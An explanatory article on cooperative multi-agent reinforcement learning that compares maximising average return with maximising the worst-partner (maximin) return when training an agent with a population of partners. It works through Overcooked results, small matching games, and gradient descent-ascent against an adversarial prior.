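# Maximin and average-return objectives for training an agent with a population of partners

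## Training one agent to work with many partners

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error to reach a shared goal. Some will later have to work with partners they did not train with, such as a person in a kitchen or a car from another manufacturer. Developers often prepare an agent for this by training it with a simulated population of partners. Improving with one partner can lower the agent's score with another, so developers have to decide how to measure success with the whole population. The usual choice is to maximise the agent's average score over the partners. Researchers have also proposed maximising the score with the worst partner (the maximin objective), maximising a smoothed version of that minimum, or reducing regret, which is the gap between the agent's score with each partner and the best score any agent could reach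 with that partner.

### Shared reward, self-play and conventions

The formal setting is a cooperative game. At any moment the game is in some state, for instance the positions of two cooks and the contents of a pot. Both players choose an action, the game moves to a new state, and both receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions: given what the player has observed so far, it assigns a probability to each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish. Since policies and games involve chance, researchers work with the expected return, which for an agent policy π and a partner policy p is

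J(π, p) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the shared reward at step t and T is the last step. Some papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.

The simplest way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it practises only with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but in those games one side's loss is the other's gain, so an opponent's mistake can only help. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive tree, the agent expects a reward of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8, but its partner's mistake leaves both players with 1.

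An agent can fail with a competent partner that has learned a different convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways of coordinating that fail when mixed. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers, and both score 1 point if they pull the same one. A self-play agent settles on an arbitrary lever and scores 1 every time with a copy of itself. With an agent from a separate training run, which has also settled on an arbitrary lever, its expected score is 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, two strangers should choose it because it is the only lever they can both single out. A self-play agent will avoid it because any other lever scores more when its partner is a copy of itself.

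Agents trained by self-play can also fail with new partners in games that people play. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited supply of hints. One type of self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 23.97 points out of a possible 25 with the partner it had trained with. When they paired it with agents of the same type from other training runs, a test called cross-play, the average fell to 2.52. In one such pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

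Two research fields study this problem. In zero-shot coordination, the goal is to train agents that work well with new partners without any joint practice. Hu and colleagues' strict version also assumes that the partner's designers are trying to solve the same problem and that neither agent's policy changes after training. Ad hoc teamwork is older and broader, and the teammates can be of any kind. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines it as developing agents that can cooperate on the fly without prior coordination, such as joint training or an agreed communication protocol. Many papers now use the two names more or less interchangeably.

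### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the evidence comes from one game, Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial cooking game as a simpler test of coordination. Over 700 papers have used it to study zero-shot coordination, according to Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid. At each step, a cook moves one cell, stands still, or interacts with whatever it is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served gives both cooks 20 points. An episode in the common version lasts 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups, or one every 40 steps on average.

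The game has five standard kitchens, called layouts, and scores from different layouts are not comparable. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each layout and measured how well they played with copies of themselves and with each other.

| Layout | What the cooks have to manage | Points with a copy of itself | Points with separately trained agents |
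|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Sharing a tiny room without blocking each other | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate rooms, each close to some stations and far from others | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | A circular corridor where both must go clockwise or both anticlockwise | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving counter | 199 | 138 |
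| Counter Circuit | A long loop where handing onions over the counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

Two layouts show almost no loss. The ring shows a large one, and clockwise agents meeting anticlockwise ones may explain only part of it. Carroll and colleagues saw a similar conflict when agents played with people. Their self-play agents usually relied on one direction of travel for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

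Clashing conventions explain only part of why agents fail with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues collected game states from matches between different agents and started training episodes from those states, while each agent still practised only with itself. Cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Since the agents had no chance to agree on conventions with each other, much of the original failure came from reaching situations they had never practised. The researchers concluded that Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. A low Overcooked return with some partner can therefore have different causes. The partner may follow an incompatible convention, play badly, or create situations the agent has never seen, for example by leaving onions in unfamiliar places.

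### Building a population and training with it

If an agent fails with strangers because it has only ever met itself, the obvious remedy is to let it meet others. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the common procedure, which has two stages:

1. Build a partner population, a finite set of n policies that differ from one another.
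2. Train one new agent. For each episode, draw a partner from the population, let the two play, and update the agent.

The partners usually stay frozen in the second stage, so the agent has to adjust to them.

The historical example is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues developed at DeepMind and described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They ran self-play 32 times, changing only the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. From each run they kept three checkpoints: the untrained network, the network when it reached half its final score, and the finished network. This gave them 96 partners. The different seeds produce different conventions, and the checkpoints add different levels of skill without extra training. In the second stage, they drew partners uniformly.

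The checkpoints mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues counted soups delivered per 540-step episode, averaged over the five layouts, so their figures are not comparable with scores from 400-step episodes. With a model that imitates human play, the agent delivered 10.6 soups, while a version trained only with finished networks delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, the full agent delivered 8.6 and the other version 1.0. Adding seeds helped less. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports 8.4 soups with the human model for 4 seeds, 10.6 for 32 and 10.8 for 128. The full method also beat self-play and the other baselines when 114 people played with the agents, which is better evidence than any score with a simulated human.

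Later methods mostly change how the first stage makes the partners diverse, and change the second stage less. Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchens as well as the partners, but their agent still learns by maximising its expected return over partners drawn from a fixed pool.

### One return for each partner

Number the partners from 1 to n. J_i(π), or J_i for short, is the expected total reward when the agent plays with partner i. An agent's performance with the population is then a list with one entry per partner,

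(J₁, J₂, …, J_n).

*PopGen* (2026) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which a cook has to switch the pot on. A self-play agent had learned to plate and serve. With a partner who filled the pot and switched it on, it served 5.55 soups per episode. With a partner who filled the pot but never switched it on, it fetched a dish 22 times per episode and served nothing. Two other partners plated and served but never fetched an onion, and since the agent never put an onion in the pot either, those pairs had nothing to cook. The agent's list, in soups per episode, is (5.55, 0, 0, 0).

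An entry of zero leaves open how much the pair could have achieved. The yardstick for that is the best response to partner i, the policy that earns the highest possible return with that partner. Its return is

J_i* = max over π of J_i(π).

With the partner who never switched the pot on, another agent in the same experiment served 0.72 soups per episode by sometimes switching it on itself, so J_i* was at least that much. (Strouse and colleagues also call the product of the second stage a best response to the population. That is a looser use of the term: such an agent does well on average and may not be the best response to any single partner.)

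A training algorithm needs one number to push up, and a list is not one number. An objective is a rule for turning the list into a number. For (5.55, 0, 0, 0) the mean is 1.39 and the minimum is 0. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, give the common rule as the expected return with partners sampled uniformly from the training set, which for a finite population is

(J₁ + J₂ + … + J_n) / n.

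The choice between maximin and average return would hardly matter if one policy could be a best response to every partner. In a long episode, an agent with a memory can partly achieve this by watching what its partner does and adapting. Wang and colleagues give their agent the history of play for this reason. But training may not produce such an agent. Ni and colleagues built a guessing game of 16 rounds in which each partner signals the numbers 1 to 4 with a private code of letters. The guesser learns the true number after every round, so an attentive one could work out the code during play. As they enlarged the pool of partners, the single agent they had trained with all of them found it harder to adapt and fell back on one fixed way of playing.

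### The two-partner game

A much smaller game isolates the conflict between partners by leaving no time to adapt. The agent and its partner each choose A or B, once and simultaneously. There are two possible partners, and the agent does not know which one it has:

- Partner E (for easy) always plays A, and a match with E pays 10.
- Partner H (for hard) always plays B, and a match with H pays 4.

A mismatch pays 0 with either of them. The agent's whole policy comes down to one number x between 0 and 1, the probability that it plays A. Its returns are

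J_E = 10x and J_H = 4(1 − x).

An agent that always plays A has the list (10, 0), one that tosses a fair coin has (5, 2), and one that always plays B has (0, 4). The best response to E is x = 1, with J_E* = 10, and the best response to H is x = 0, with J_H* = 4, so no policy is a best response to both. Raising x by 0.1 adds 1 point to the return with E and subtracts 0.4 from the return with H. The names "easy" and "hard" fit most policies, but an agent that always plays B gets 0 with the "easy" partner and 4 with the "hard" one, so how hard a partner is also depends on the agent.

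## How maximising the average return neglects hard partners

An agent that maximises its average return can give up on a hard partner if doing so gains more points with the others than it loses with that partner. In the two-partner game, it ends up always playing A, which earns 10 with partner E and nothing with partner H. Whether the same happens in a larger game depends on how training combines the partners and on what the agent can find out about its partner during play.

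### The average objective and its gradient

An agent's policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. The algorithm chooses each step from the gradient (written ∇), a list with one slope for each weight, which gives the rate at which the return changes as that weight increases. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the average return J_avg has the gradient

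∇J_avg = (∇J₁ + ∇J₂ + … + ∇J_n) / n.

A step in this direction can lower the return with one partner, as long as the gains with the others are larger.

The algorithm has no direct access to these slopes and estimates them from play. A standard formula for this is the policy gradient:

∇J_i = E[ (∇log π(a₀|s₀) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)) × (r₀ + … + r_T) ],

where π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the agent chooses action a_t in state s_t. The first bracket is the change in the weights that would make the agent's actions in that episode more likely. The second is the episode's total reward. So the agent plays an episode with a randomly drawn partner, and the algorithm then makes every action in it more likely, in proportion to the total reward. Over many episodes these changes average out to ∇J_avg.

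This is still the standard way to train a cooperative agent. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, describe maximising the expected return over uniformly sampled partners as an established paradigm, and they train their own agents that way. Ni and colleagues do the same with the single agent in their comparisons, drawing one of ten partners at random for each episode. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) uses a close variant, in which the main agent maximises the sum of its returns with a copy of itself and with every partner. This is equivalent to maximising the average return with the copy counted as one more partner. One exception is *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), whose agent meets some kinds of partner more often than others during training, depending on the returns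 it earns with them.

### Why a high return alone attracts nothing

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, argue that the average objective may produce an agent that exploits easy partners and ignores hard ones, because easy partners bring much higher returns. They therefore draw hard partners more often in their method, MEP. The policy gradient appears at first to support their argument, because it scales each episode's update by the total reward, so an episode worth 200 points changes the weights ten times as much as a similar episode worth 20.

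A high return with a partner does not by itself move the policy towards that partner. If H added a 100-point bonus to every game, whatever the agent did, the return with H would be 104 − 4x, far above any return with E. The slopes would still be −4 with H and +10 with E, so the average objective would still lead to x = 1. The agent would then neglect the partner with the higher return.

The policy gradient gives the same result. If an agent plays A half the time and x is its only weight, the first bracket in the formula is +2 when the agent plays A and −2 when it plays B. Without the bonus, a game with H contributes 0 after A and −2 × 4 = −8 after B, which averages to −4. With the bonus, it contributes +2 × 100 = 200 after A and −2 × 104 = −208 after B, which also averages to −4. In any game, the probabilities of all possible episodes add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less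 likely by the same total amount. A constant added to every return therefore cancels out of the expected gradient.

The bonus does add noise. A single game now gives an estimate of 200 or −208 for a slope of −4, and it takes about 2,600 games with H to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. Most training algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of what the agent normally earns. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because of the same cancellation. In Sriraman and colleagues' agents, the network that estimates the baseline also learns to predict which partner is playing.

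The slope of the return with each partner even gives a reason to expect the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues describe. Once the agent has reached the best possible return with an easy partner, it can raise the average only by improving with other partners. The average objective rewards those improvements as long as they outweigh any losses elsewhere.

The claim may still hold in many cases, because the agent often has more return to lose with partners it already does well with. In the *PopGen* kitchen, suppose the agent could learn to switch the pot on, but only by getting slightly worse at plating and serving. If this gained it 0.72 soups per episode with the partner who never switches the pot on, losing 13% of the 5.55 soups it gets with its best partner would cancel the gain.

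In an appendix to the 2021 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues also point out that uniform sampling gives no guarantee about the worst partner. This follows from the definitions, since no policy can have a higher minimum return than the one that maximises the minimum. The definitions don't show how far the worst return falls or why. It could fall for at least three reasons: the agent may have to act before it can tell which partner it has, the hard partner's rewards may be too rare to learn from, or the network and the training run may be too small for the number of partners.

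### Conflicting conventions

The two-partner game is a pure case of conflicting conventions. Its average return is

(10x + 4(1 − x)) / 2 = (4 + 6x) / 2,

which rises by 3 for each unit of x, whatever x is. The maximum is at x = 1, where the returns are (10, 0) and the average is 5. An agent that starts by tossing a coin has the returns (5, 2). Training then doubles its return with E and removes the 2 points it was earning with H. Longer training only brings the return with H closer to zero, and a larger network would not help either, because the whole policy is one number.

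The result also depends on how many partners of each kind the population contains. With two copies of H for every E, the slope of the average is (10 − 4 − 4) / 3, which is positive, so the agent still always plays A. With three copies of H, the slope is (10 − 4 − 4 − 4) / 4, which is negative, so the agent always plays B, earning 4 with each H and nothing with E. Maximising the average can therefore neglect the partner with the higher possible return if that partner is rare enough.

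Wang and colleagues give another one-step example. Two agents each pick one of two objects at the same time, and they score 1 point only if they pick different ones. One teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. If the agent takes the first object with probability y, it earns an average of 1 − y with the first teammate and y with the second. It cannot be a best response to both, because the first requires y = 0 and the second requires y = 1.

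The average in this game is (1 − y + y) / 2 = 1/2 for every value of y, so its gradient is zero everywhere. An agent that always fails with one teammate scores as well as one that succeeds half the time with each, so the objective neither rewards nor prevents neglect. Chance differences in the starting weights, or in the partners the agent meets, can determine which teammate it fails with.

Zhao and colleagues write the agent's policy as a function of the current state alone, which makes this kind of conflict more likely. In Overcooked the state includes the kitchen, so an onion left on a counter may reveal something about the partner. But two partners can leave the kitchen in the same state and need different responses, and an agent without memory must then act without knowing which partner it has.

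### Rewards too rare to learn from

A partner can also be hard to learn from when there is no conflict. Overcooked gives no reward until a cook serves a soup. In one of the games Sriraman and colleagues use, two agents have to meet at one of six landmarks, and they must commit to a landmark before they see any reward for it. If every episode with a partner ends with a total reward of zero, every policy gradient estimate from those episodes is zero too.

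Suppose, for example, that the agent can recognise its partners from the start, and that it earns 4 points with a hard partner only if it chooses the right action ten times in a row. If it chooses the right action with probability p each time, its average return with that partner is 4p¹⁰, and the slope with respect to p is 40p⁹. At p = 0.5, the agent succeeds in one episode out of 1,024, and the slope is 0.078. An easy partner that gives 10 points for a single right action has a slope of 10, which is 128 times as steep. At p = 0.9, the hard partner's slope is about 15, steeper than the easy partner's. The policy that maximises the average return earns full points with both partners, and the agent would reach it with enough training. If training stops early, the agent will appear to have ignored the hard partner.

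Rare rewards do more damage when they coincide with a conflict between partners. If practice with easy partners pushes p down from 0.5 to 0.4, the slope with the hard partner falls to about a seventh of its size, so an already weak signal nearly disappears. Developers often respond with reward shaping, which gives extra points for useful intermediate steps. Zhao and colleagues, for example, list a shaping period of 5 million steps in training runs of 11 million.

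An agent that has never succeeded with either kind of partner cannot tell from rewards alone a partner with whom rewards are rare from one with whom nothing works. Wang and colleagues point out that an incompetent teammate produces low returns whatever the agent does, so practice with it teaches the agent little about coordination. The agent loses almost nothing by neglecting such a teammate, but it loses 4 points per episode by neglecting the partner in the example.

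### Too little capacity or practice

Even when the policy with the highest average return would work well with every partner, training may not find it. In the guessing game, Ni and colleagues' single agent settled on one fixed way of playing. They explain that to adapt, an agent has to learn several strategies, remember what its partner has done, and use that memory to choose between them. A single strategy that works tolerably with most partners is much easier to learn. It is also a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the weights make it worse, so gradient steps tend to stop there.

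They found a milder version of this in Overcooked. On the Counter Circuit layout, they varied the training pool between 5 and 75 partners and tested the agents with 25 held-out partners. Larger pools helped the single agent, but a set of specialist agents, each trained for one group of similar partners, gained more from the same pools. This suggests that the single agent did not learn all it could from the larger pools.

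Zhang and colleagues report a related failure by an earlier group, which tried to vary the partners and the kitchens at the same time and could not get good performance with standard models. Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. The agent performed well, and its score with independently trained partners dropped when they removed this training. They kept the average-return objective, so the obstacle in this case was what the network learned to represent.

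Uniform sampling also gives rare conventions very little practice time, because each partner gets the same share of the episodes. Sriraman and colleagues tested this with a matching game that had four conventions. All four gave the same reward, but two covered one action each, one covered two and one covered six. Self-play mostly found the convention with six actions, so the population had only a few partners for the rarest ones. They trained one agent on this population and others on populations that gave each convention about equal weight, then tested every agent with four partners, one for each convention. Rebalancing raised the return by up to 40%.

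Lack of practice seems the most likely cause of this result, though Sriraman and colleagues did not check whether longer training on the original population would have removed the gap. The size of the returns cannot explain the gap, because every convention gave the same return. Conflict is not a good explanation either, since the agents could see their partner's recent actions and respond to them.

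### When the agent can recognise its partner

The conflict between partners disappears if the agent can recognise each partner and then play the best response to that partner. No policy can earn more than J_i* with partner i, so a policy that earns J_i* with every partner maximises both the average and the minimum return, for any mix of these partners in the population.

A longer version of the two-partner game shows how close an agent can come to this. The agent now plays ten rounds with the same partner and sees the partner's move after each round. Each partner still repeats its one move, so seeing it once is enough to identify the partner. From round two onwards the agent can match every time, which is worth 9 × 10 = 90 points with E and 9 × 4 = 36 with H. Only the first round is blind. If x is now the probability of playing A in that round, the returns are

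J_E = 90 + 10x and J_H = 36 + 4(1 − x) = 40 − 4x.

The average is (130 + 6x) / 2, which is highest at x = 1, where the returns are (100, 36). The maximin objective depends only on the lower return, which is always the one with H, so it is highest at x = 0, where the returns are (90, 40).

| Agent in the ten-round game | Return with E | Return with H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, average objective | 100 | 0 | 50 |
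| Memory, average objective | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| Memory, maximin objective | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Knows its partner before round one | 100 | 40 | 70 |

Memory raises the return with H from 0 to 36 without any change to the objective, because the agent can learn a separate response to each partner. Its play after seeing A affects only its return with E, and its play after seeing B affects only its return with H. The two gradients therefore no longer oppose each other on these choices, and the average objective trains both correctly. The gradients still conflict over the first round, where the slope of the average is +3, as in the one-round game.

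The remaining neglect shrinks as the game gets longer. Over T rounds, an agent trained on the average return misses one of its T possible matches with H, which is all of them in a one-round game, 10% over ten rounds and 1% over a hundred. This assumes that one move identifies the partner and that a wrong guess does no lasting harm. Both assumptions can fail in a kitchen, where two partners may behave identically until the difference matters and a bad first minute can leave onions in the wrong pot.

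### Identifying partners in practice

Agents with memory can learn to identify their partners when trained only on the average objective, at least in simple games. Sriraman and colleagues train their agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They test them in a matching game with eight actions and 20 trials, where each test partner always repeats the same action. When all actions earn the same reward, even a perfect agent has only a one-in-eight chance of matching in the first trial. It can then match in all the others, for an average of 19.125 matches out of 20, or 95.6%. An agent trained on a Fictitious Co-Play population scored 95.2%, and the best agent in the comparison scored 95.6%. Neither can have failed completely with any of the eight partners, because an agent that did so could not have scored above 84%.

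This did not work with every training population. An agent with the same type of network scored only 69% when trained on partners from a different method, CoMeDi. This was probably because those partners did not cover all eight actions, so the agent never learned to respond to some of them.

Agents can also learn this ability in games where the players' interests partly conflict. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent trained with a pool of fixed policies learned to find the best response to whichever one it faced within a single episode. A second agent, trained only against this adaptive one, learned to exploit its adaptation. That risk does not arise when both players receive the same reward.

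Other researchers build the identification step by hand. Ni and colleagues base theirs on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure how similar the partners are. The partners come in pairs that trained together, and the similarity of two pairs is their total return after swapping members, divided by the total return of the original pairs.
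2. Group similar partners into clusters, and train one specialist agent for each cluster.
3. Train a network for each cluster to predict what its partners are about to do, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Train one more network on the partners from all clusters.
4. During play, find the cluster whose predictions for the current partner are closest to those of the general network, and let that cluster's specialist choose the actions.

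In the ten-round game, E and H would be in separate clusters, because the best response to either one would earn nothing with the other. The method starts each episode with a randomly chosen specialist, so it would play A in the first round half the time. If it then identified the partner correctly, its returns would be (95, 38), halfway between the average and maximin solutions.

Ni and colleagues tested this method on seven Overcooked layouts with partners the agents had not met. It matched or beat a single agent on six of the seven, and on all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. Removing either the clusters or the selection step lowered the score. But the reported scores are averages over partners, so they do not show whether the hardest partners benefited. Each specialist also maximises its average return over its own cluster, so it can neglect a partner within that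 cluster.

Several other methods also match the partner to a known type but identify the type differently. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model classifies the teammate from a description of typical behaviours, and the agent takes the matching best response from a library. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent classifier to recognise known teams without ever having access to the full state of the game or the teammates' actions. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* allows for partners who change strategy partway through an episode. Its agent keeps estimating how well each known strategy predicts the partner's next action and switches when another strategy starts predicting better.

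Identifying a partner is still difficult when one or two moves are not enough. Gessler and colleagues designed new Overcooked layouts, including some in which no fixed policy can coordinate with a stranger, so the two players have to work out a shared signal during the game. Every method they tried struggled with many of the new layouts, especially those that required this kind of adaptation.

Finding out more about a partner can also take time away from playing well with it. Most of the agents that Sriraman and colleagues compared adopt a fixed partner's convention within one to three steps, even when it is the least valuable one. That is the right response to a partner who cannot change, but an adaptable partner could switch to a better convention. The researchers therefore added adaptable partners, who can follow several conventions, to the training population. The resulting agent spends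 three to six steps trying out better conventions before it adopts a fixed partner's convention. When conventions differed in value, it earned 10 to 50% more with adaptable partners than the other agents did, and up to 5% less with fixed ones. It was still maximising average return, so the mix of partners in the population determined how much return it gave up with fixed partners to do better with adaptable ones.

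## Maximising the return with the worst partner

The maximin objective scores an agent by its lowest return in the population, so the agent cannot make up for failing with one partner by doing better with another. Formally, it is

max over π of min over i of J_i(π).

The maximin objective selects the policy whose return with its worst partner is highest. In the two-partner game, the maximin agent plays A with probability 2/7 and has an expected return of 20/7, or about 2.86, with either partner. The agent that maximises the average return earns 10 with E and nothing with H.

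### Wald's decision rule

The rule comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald studied how to choose a statistical procedure when the loss depends on an unknown fact. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, describes two solutions. One minimises an average of the risk, meaning the expected loss, over the possible facts, and the other minimises the maximum risk. If each partner is a possible fact and a high return is a low loss, the first solution corresponds to the average objective and the second to maximin.

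The average solution needs a prior, which gives a probability for each possible fact. According to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews, Wald's first paper on the subject, from 1939, contained the idea of a least favourable prior, the prior that makes the best procedure's result as bad as possible. This idea has a direct counterpart for partners.

### A game against an adversarial prior

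Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat maximin training as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. The adversary chooses a prior β, which gives each partner i a probability β_i. The agent's expected return is then

U(π, β) = β₁J₁(π) + β₂J₂(π) + … + β_nJ_n(π).

The agent chooses π to maximise U, and the adversary chooses β to minimise it. If β is uniform, U is the average return. The idea extends *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), where the uncertainty is about the environment. A partner whose policy never changes can be treated as part of the environment, so much of the theory also applies here.

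Suppose first that the adversary can see the agent's policy. It then gains nothing by choosing a distribution instead of a single partner, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest entry. For example, if the agent tosses a coin in the two-partner game, its return is 5 with E and 2 with H. A prior with probability b on E gives 5b + 2(1 − b) = 2 + 3b, which is lowest when b = 0 and all the weight is on H. For every policy, the minimum over distributions equals the minimum over partners, so the game has the same solution as the maximin objective.

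Distributions over partners matter when the adversary has to choose without seeing the policy. Suppose the agent can only always play A or always play B. If the agent commits first, the adversary picks the partner who plays the other action, and the agent gets 0. If the adversary commits first, choosing the partner who plays A with probability b, the agent can get the larger of 10b and 4(1 − b). The adversary minimises this by setting b = 2/7, so the agent gets 20/7 instead of 0.

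The advantage of moving second disappears if the agent may randomise. By playing A with probability 2/7, it secures 20/7 even when it commits first. A game has a value when both orders of play give the same result, as they do here:

max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β).

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a value for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options, as long as both players can randomise. Villin and colleagues apply it by noting that a finite number of states, actions and time steps allows only finitely many deterministic policies d. A policy that randomises is equivalent to a lottery that picks each d with some probability φ(d). The expected return is then the sum of φ(d) × β_i × J_i(d) over all policies d and partners i. This is linear in both the agent's probabilities φ and the adversary's probabilities β,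 as the theorem requires. The population must also be finite, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave the general case of infinitely many environments open.

The proof works only for partners with fixed policies. Villin and colleagues also include games in which the agent plays with copies of itself, where the return is no longer linear. An agent that always plays A, or always plays B, matches its copy every time, but one that tosses a coin between A and B matches an independent copy only half the time. A neural network may also be unable to represent the policy that solves the game.

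### The solution of the two-partner game

The agent's lowest return is the smaller of 10x and 4(1 − x). Below x = 2/7 the worst partner is E, and raising x by 0.1 adds 1 point to the minimum. Above 2/7 the worst partner is H, and raising x by 0.1 takes away 0.4. The best choice is where the two lines cross:

10x = 4(1 − x), so x = 2/7 and J_E = J_H = 20/7.

The average return falls from 5 to 2.86. Compared with always playing A, the agent gains 2.86 points with H and loses 7.14 with E, so it loses 2.5 points for every point it gains.

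The adversarial prior puts 2/7 on E and 5/7 on H. With these weights the expected return is

(2/7) × 10x + (5/7) × 4(1 − x) = 20/7

for every x, so no policy can earn more than 20/7. With more weight on E, an agent that always plays A would earn more, and with more weight on H, an agent that always plays B would.

The maximin agent earns 20/7 per game with any mix of E and H, while an agent that always plays A earns 10 times the share of E. The maximin agent is therefore better only if fewer than 2/7 of the partners it will meet are like E. With an even mix, it earns 2.14 points less per game than the agent that always plays A, in exchange for protection against a worse mix.

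The two returns can differ at the solution. In the ten-round version of the game, an agent with memory can earn at least 90 with E but at most 40 with H. The adversarial prior then puts all its weight on H. In general, it gives weight only to partners with whom the maximin agent earns its lowest return.

### Why training on the worst prior is not enough

In the two-partner game, calculating the adversarial prior once and then training an agent in the usual way, with partners drawn from that prior, does not reliably maximise the return with the worst partner. Every x earns 20/7 under the prior, so x = 1 is a best response even though it earns nothing with H. Villin and colleagues warn that a best response to a fixed worst prior is optimal for that prior but has no guarantee under any other.

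A small error in the prior makes the learned policy more extreme. If the prior puts 0.30 on E, the slope of the expected return is 0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 4 = 0.2, so the agent learns to always play A. If it puts 0.27 on E, the slope is about −0.2 and the agent learns to always play B.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same pattern with two randomly generated environments, though they measured regret instead of return. At the worst prior, two policies tied as best responses, but each did worse than the other in one environment. The policy that solved the game was a mixture of the two and had the same regret in both environments. For any fixed prior, some deterministic policy is optimal, so training on that prior gives the agent no reason to learn the mixture.

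### Gradient descent-ascent

Villin and colleagues therefore train the policy and the prior together, with an algorithm called gradient descent-ascent. The policy climbs the slope of U while the prior descends it:

1. Start with a random policy and a uniform prior.
2. Estimate the return J_i with each partner.
3. Subtract from each weight β_i a small multiple of J_i. The multiple is the prior's step size, and J_i is the slope of U with respect to β_i. High returns reduce a weight the most, so the prior shifts towards partners with low returns.
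4. Project the result back to a distribution. The new weights usually no longer add up to 1, and some may be negative, so the algorithm replaces them with the closest set of weights that forms a proper distribution.
5. Update the policy with an ordinary policy gradient step, in which each partner counts in proportion to its weight before step 3.
6. Repeat from step 2. At the end, return one of the policies from the run, chosen at random.

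Suppose the agent in the two-partner game starts at x = 0.5, with step sizes of 0.02 for the prior and 0.01 for the policy. Its returns with the two partners are (5, 2). Step 3 changes the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.46), which add up to 0.86. The projection adds 0.07 to each weight so that they sum to 1, which gives (0.47, 0.53). The slope of U under the old weights is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so x rises to 0.53.

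This first step moves x away from 2/7, because E still has too much weight. As the prior moves towards H, the slope turns negative and x falls. Once x is below 2/7, E is the worst partner and regains weight, and x rises again. With these step sizes, x never settles. It cycles between 0 and about 0.6, taking a little under 50 steps each time.

The last policy could therefore come from any point in the cycle, which is one reason not to simply keep it. The other is that the convergence guarantee only covers the average over the whole run. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with suitable step sizes, the policies are on average close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy noticeably improves the worst case. The proof does not show which policies are close, but a policy picked at random from the run is, in expectation, as close as the average.

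A single policy picked at random from the run can still be poor. In the example, it might have x = 0.6, which earns only 1.6 with H. A developer could instead pick a new policy from the run for every game, so that the agent plays A about 30% of the time, close to the solution. Smaller policy steps also help. With steps a hundredth of the size, x ends up within about 0.03 of 2/7 and stays there.

The guarantee also assumes that the policy stores separate action probabilities for every possible history of play, which a neural network does not do. For larger games, Villin and colleagues estimate returns from sampled episodes, with partners drawn from the current prior. A partner with zero weight in the prior would never play, so its estimated return would go out of date. To prevent this, they kept a 5% chance of drawing a partner at random in their cooking experiments. This training raised the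 worst return well above that of uniform sampling.

### Duplicates and ignored improvements

Adding a copy of a partner to the population changes the average return but not the minimum. Three copies of H were enough to switch the average-return agent from always playing A to always playing B. The maximin solution stays at x = 2/7 however many copies there are, and the adversarial prior divides the probability of 5/7 among them. This stability is useful because the number of similar partners often depends on how developers happened to generate the population. In Sriraman and colleagues' matching game, for example, self-play mostly produced partners with the same convention.

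Decision theorists have long discussed this property. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom in this tradition, column duplication, says that repeating a possible state of the world should not affect the choice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which choosing by the average violates this axiom. One option returns 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other returns 1 and 7. The first option has the higher average, 5 compared with 4. After the second state is split into two identical ones, the averages are 4 and 5, so the second option is chosen instead. Maximin chooses the first option both times, because its minimum is 2 and the other's is 1.

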